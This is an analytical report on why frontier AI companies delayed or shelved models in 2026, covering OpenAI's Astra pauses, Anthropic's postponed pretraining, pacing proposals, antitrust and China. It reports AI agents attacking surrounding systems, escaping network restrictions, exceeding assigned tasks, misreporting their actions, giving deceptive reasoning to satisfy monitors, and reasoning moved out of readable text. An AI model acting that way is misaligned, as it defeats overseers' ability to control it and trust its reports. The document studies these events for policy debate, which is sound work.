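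The extra work seems to have helped. OpenAI built tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack, and checked whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI had concentrated on teaching Astra to respect security restrictions, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would behave in situations unlike the incident.

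Astra may be harder to supervise in another way. According to Rediff, reports suggested that it used "recurrent depth", a design that lowers cost and improves performance but moves some of the model's reasoning out of readable text. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, called this "the single worst development for AI security and safety to date". He had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, largely by reading the agents' written reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the concern rested on "confused reporting" and that the change was more limited than some reports implied. If Greenblatt is right, OpenAI spent several weeks adding safeguards to a model whose design had weakened another safeguard, so a later release date does not guarantee a safer model.

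In late September another OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable systems with outside tools, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The following week it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*. It did not always report its actions accurately, and it sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking. It was also less likely to give up before finishing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

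Shelving GPT-6.1 probably hurt OpenAI less than it might seem. Few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so the safety problem was also a commercial one. OpenAI also had other new models to sell. Gangwar (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, so customers waited at most two months longer than planned for a successor to GPT-6 Astra.

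### Promises to slow down together

A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

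According to the letter, each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. OpenAI endorsed the effort but expected pacing to be needed only "at some point in the future", according to a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Yet OpenAI paused some of its own training that summer without any agreement. This shows that a company can make a short pause alone, though the letter may be right that none will make a long one.

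John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder now serving as chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such knowledge could matter a great deal, because companies in the middle range hold back only if they expect their rivals to do the same. But a company learns little about what a rival will do next month from the support of that rival's employees for future tools.

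The pressure to say something more definite grew in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His comments drew more than 150 million views. That week Altman told a company-wide meeting that OpenAI could slow down, perhaps together with several other developers, but that some might not agree. *OpenAI open to slowing cutting-edge AI, CEO Sam Altman tells staff*, by Ghaffary and Metz, attributes this account to people familiar with the meeting. It also quotes Pachocki's hope for voluntary slowdowns "to become commonplace until shared safety bars are established".

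In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which had sped up progress since about the summer. He also feared that within six to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the internet. Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thought researchers could learn a lot from current models, and argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

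He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed to do this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, in ways that each side can verify.

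Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give evaluators the same access. Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", though details remained to be settled, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*. None of the three named a model he would delay or gave a date. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities from the public would not address Amodei's worry about AI that speeds up research inside a company.

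Companies kept launching products. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 28 September, the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, and the cheaper Haiku 5.5 on 7 October. OpenAI began introducing a new ChatGPT interface for GPT-6 on 7 October too, and Google announced an agent for office work the next day. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* cited these as signs that there was no pause. They are weak evidence that the chief executives were insincere, because Amodei had written that pacing did not mean halting technical progress, and a cheaper small model does little to advance the frontier. Google's model releases are stronger evidence against a slowdown. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account of the debate, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

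### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic's clearest slowdown came in November. On November 24, Axios reported that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI feared their unreleased models were becoming too powerful to control. Axios cited more than two dozen sources, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some models gave deceptive explanations of their reasoning, apparently to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees disagreed about whether the companies should keep such models for internal use or stop training new ones, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

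An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. The sources were anonymous, but their number and their spread across two competing companies make it unlikely that only a few unhappy employees were worried.

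Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and that Amodei acknowledged "costly delays".

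The table compares the main delays at the two companies.

| Work or capability | Length of delay | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Some of OpenAI's most advanced training | Two weeks | Smaller runs resumed first, under stricter controls |
| OpenAI's largest training run for later versions of Astra | From after the July attack to 28 August | Preparation of Astra for release |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | "Several weeks" | Sales of GPT-5.6 Sol |
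| Astra's most advanced hacking functions | No end date at launch | Use by a small group of testers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 followed in November | Sales of GPT-6 Astra |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks | Other research |
| General release of Anthropic's new frontier models | No end date in the announcement | Sales of existing models |
| Use of a new frontier model in Anthropic's research on later ones | 14 days per model | Safety research |

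The hacking functions are the clearest example of a company releasing a model while withholding a particular ability from most customers. In most other cases, companies delayed whole models or stages of training.

A company can still use a model that it holds back from release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2" in August. Its staff used the model heavily for programming and generating data, but the company had no plans to sell it. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release, so Model 2 is not evidence of a slowdown. Daily Sabah reported that an Anthropic mathematician also used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Only the delays to training and the 14-day rule directly slow the work that Amodei fears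 most.

The 14-day rule also gives a rough measure of competitive pressure. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build its successor, while Anthropic's own rule requires only 14. The company may need time to learn how to manage a longer wait, but the difference is what one would expect if it would accept a strict rule if its rivals had to follow it too.

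### Why did they slow down?

Alarm at the Hugging Face attack is the best explanation for OpenAI's pause in training. The pause came soon after the attack, and OpenAI used it to strengthen the barriers that had failed. The September pause also followed an agent's escape, and GPT-6.1 had a similar tendency to exceed its authority. Before the attack, OpenAI's leaders had told worried employees that tests had to go ahead quickly to keep releases on time. The schedule seems to have outweighed such concerns until the danger became hard to ignore.

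OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also contributed to Astra's delay, because it required stronger safeguards once the company could not rule out that Astra had critical hacking abilities. The attack probably made this rule harder to interpret leniently, since it had shown what a model with such abilities could do. But the attack does not explain the delay by itself, as Astra was not involved.

Anthropic's reasons are less certain. Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the November delay. He had already urged every developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, and Anthropic had had milder incidents of its own. The employees' fears became public only six days before the announcement. By then Anthropic must already have missed or changed its November schedule, though debate inside the company could still have influenced the decision.

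Legal exposure probably mattered more in the autumn than in July. California did not sue OpenAI until November, so the suit can't have caused the earlier delays, though OpenAI's lawyers may have expected something like it. Politicians were making threats by September. Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to withdraw GPT-6 Astra if it could not guarantee the model's safety, and Representative Ro Khanna called for criminal penalties, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Two weeks later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. The threats could have made that decision easier, but the test results were a sufficient reason for it.

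Plans to sell shares to the public pushed the companies toward both speed and caution. Investors want growth, but a company about to sell shares also has much to lose from another attack by its own agents. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) observed that in early September Anthropic was close to publishing its prospectus and sounded more commercial than OpenAI. After customers complained about refusals, Anthropic released models that would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often. OpenAI, which was further from a share sale, warned customers that Astra's safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. On this evidence, the approaching share sale encouraged Anthropic to please customers, though reducing mistaken refusals need not make a model dangerous.

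Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company announced its delay 11 days later, too late to affect the offering price. The timing may be a coincidence, and the dates don't show when Anthropic decided on the delay. The share sale is a poor explanation for the delay itself, because by then Anthropic had public shareholders who could punish it for slowing down. At OpenAI, Altman suggested delaying the company's offering to concentrate on safety. OpenAI had reportedly been considering a later date in July anyway, so the safety work may have been a convenient reason as well as a real one.

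The government had asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 in June, but there is little evidence that it asked for the later delays. A White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plans for Astra. Trump's review of new models was voluntary, and he opposed a coordinated slowdown, so a company that wanted to please him had no obvious reason to shelve GPT-6.1.

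Confidence that rivals would also slow down is the weakest explanation. OpenAI paused its training before any of the September promises. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with lower prices for typical work, in the same week that OpenAI released Astra, and Google launched two models that week. Altman told his staff that some developers might refuse to cooperate. Anthropic also postponed its next model after Google released Gemini 4.

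Expectations about rivals may still matter, however. Amodei wrote that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company can usually lose a few weeks without falling hopelessly behind. No developer stopped for a year, which would have been a much greater sacrifice. Anthropic has promised to extend its delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its progress. Doing so while Google was clearly ahead would be much stronger evidence that a developer can resist pressure from its rivals.

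### Would a joint slowdown be legal?

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Competition law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing to give customers less, and a promise to improve products more slowly could count as such an agreement.

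The companies' best reply is that they decided separately. OpenAI had paused training before Amodei's essay, Anthropic offered its first step without conditions, and all of them kept launching products. The endorsements were vague, which made them a weak basis for a slowdown but also makes them weak evidence of an unlawful deal. A precise agreement on training limits would do more for safety but carry a greater legal risk.

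Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from competition law for talks about safety, but Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. *AI & Antitrust*, from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the Chamber opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which subjects companies may discuss, but it would protect them less than a law requiring each of them to slow down, because under such a law they would not need to agree among themselves.

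### Who would gain from a legal speed limit?

In November Amodei asked for such a law. Besides the 60-to-90-day wait, it would require risk assessments before training, independent tests, and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block training or releases it judged too dangerous. Axios' *AI leaders beg* reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic was seeking rules that would serve its own interests.

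Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made the charge in more detail, according to a summary by Freedom Bunker. He argued that only rich companies can afford the lawyers such rules require, so they would end up writing the rules and shutting others out. He also objected that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI without addressing how to control the officials who would have the power to stop it.

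Amodei's other demands make it less likely that he simply wanted protection. A company that wanted protection would probably ask for one weak national law that replaced state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes him asking instead for a national minimum that states could exceed, and for companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. If the waiting period applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's own rule does, it would slow the leader more than the companies trying to catch up. But audits and permanent evaluators would still take a larger share of a new competitor's budget than of Anthropic's. Le Pogam's point about officials is also still fair, since a regulator could misuse the power to block a model.

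### What about China?

If American companies slowed down alone, Chinese developers might overtake them. Amodei agrees that a slowdown must not let China overtake America and its allies, so he proposes to slow China as well by restricting its access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. He also wants better protection against theft and unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

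Amodei estimates that American models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up between 12% and 23% of that lead if Chinese developers kept going at full speed. Two 90-day waits a year would use up about six months, the whole lead at the lower estimate, if companies did nothing useful in the meantime. In practice, they would lose less because they could study and sell the new model while continuing research with older ones. Chinese developers that depend on distillation might also slow down if stronger American models came out later.

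Fear of China is therefore a much better argument against a long pause by America alone than against delays of a few weeks. It would be a stronger argument against Amodei's proposed law if Chinese developers were closer to American ones than he believes, or if chip controls worked badly.

### Is pacing enough?

Other critics think Amodei asked for too little. Khanna wanted a ban on AI that improves itself, and Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported. Amodei answered that stopping AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop developing AI if it no longer believed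 companies could do so safely.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi agreed with much of the proposed law but saw no explanation of how Anthropic would learn that it could no longer build AI safely. Outside evaluators are supposed to help, but according to the same post, the companies have not given them the full access an employee has, partly to protect their technical secrets. Competition may therefore limit even the promise that Anthropic and OpenAI found easiest to make.
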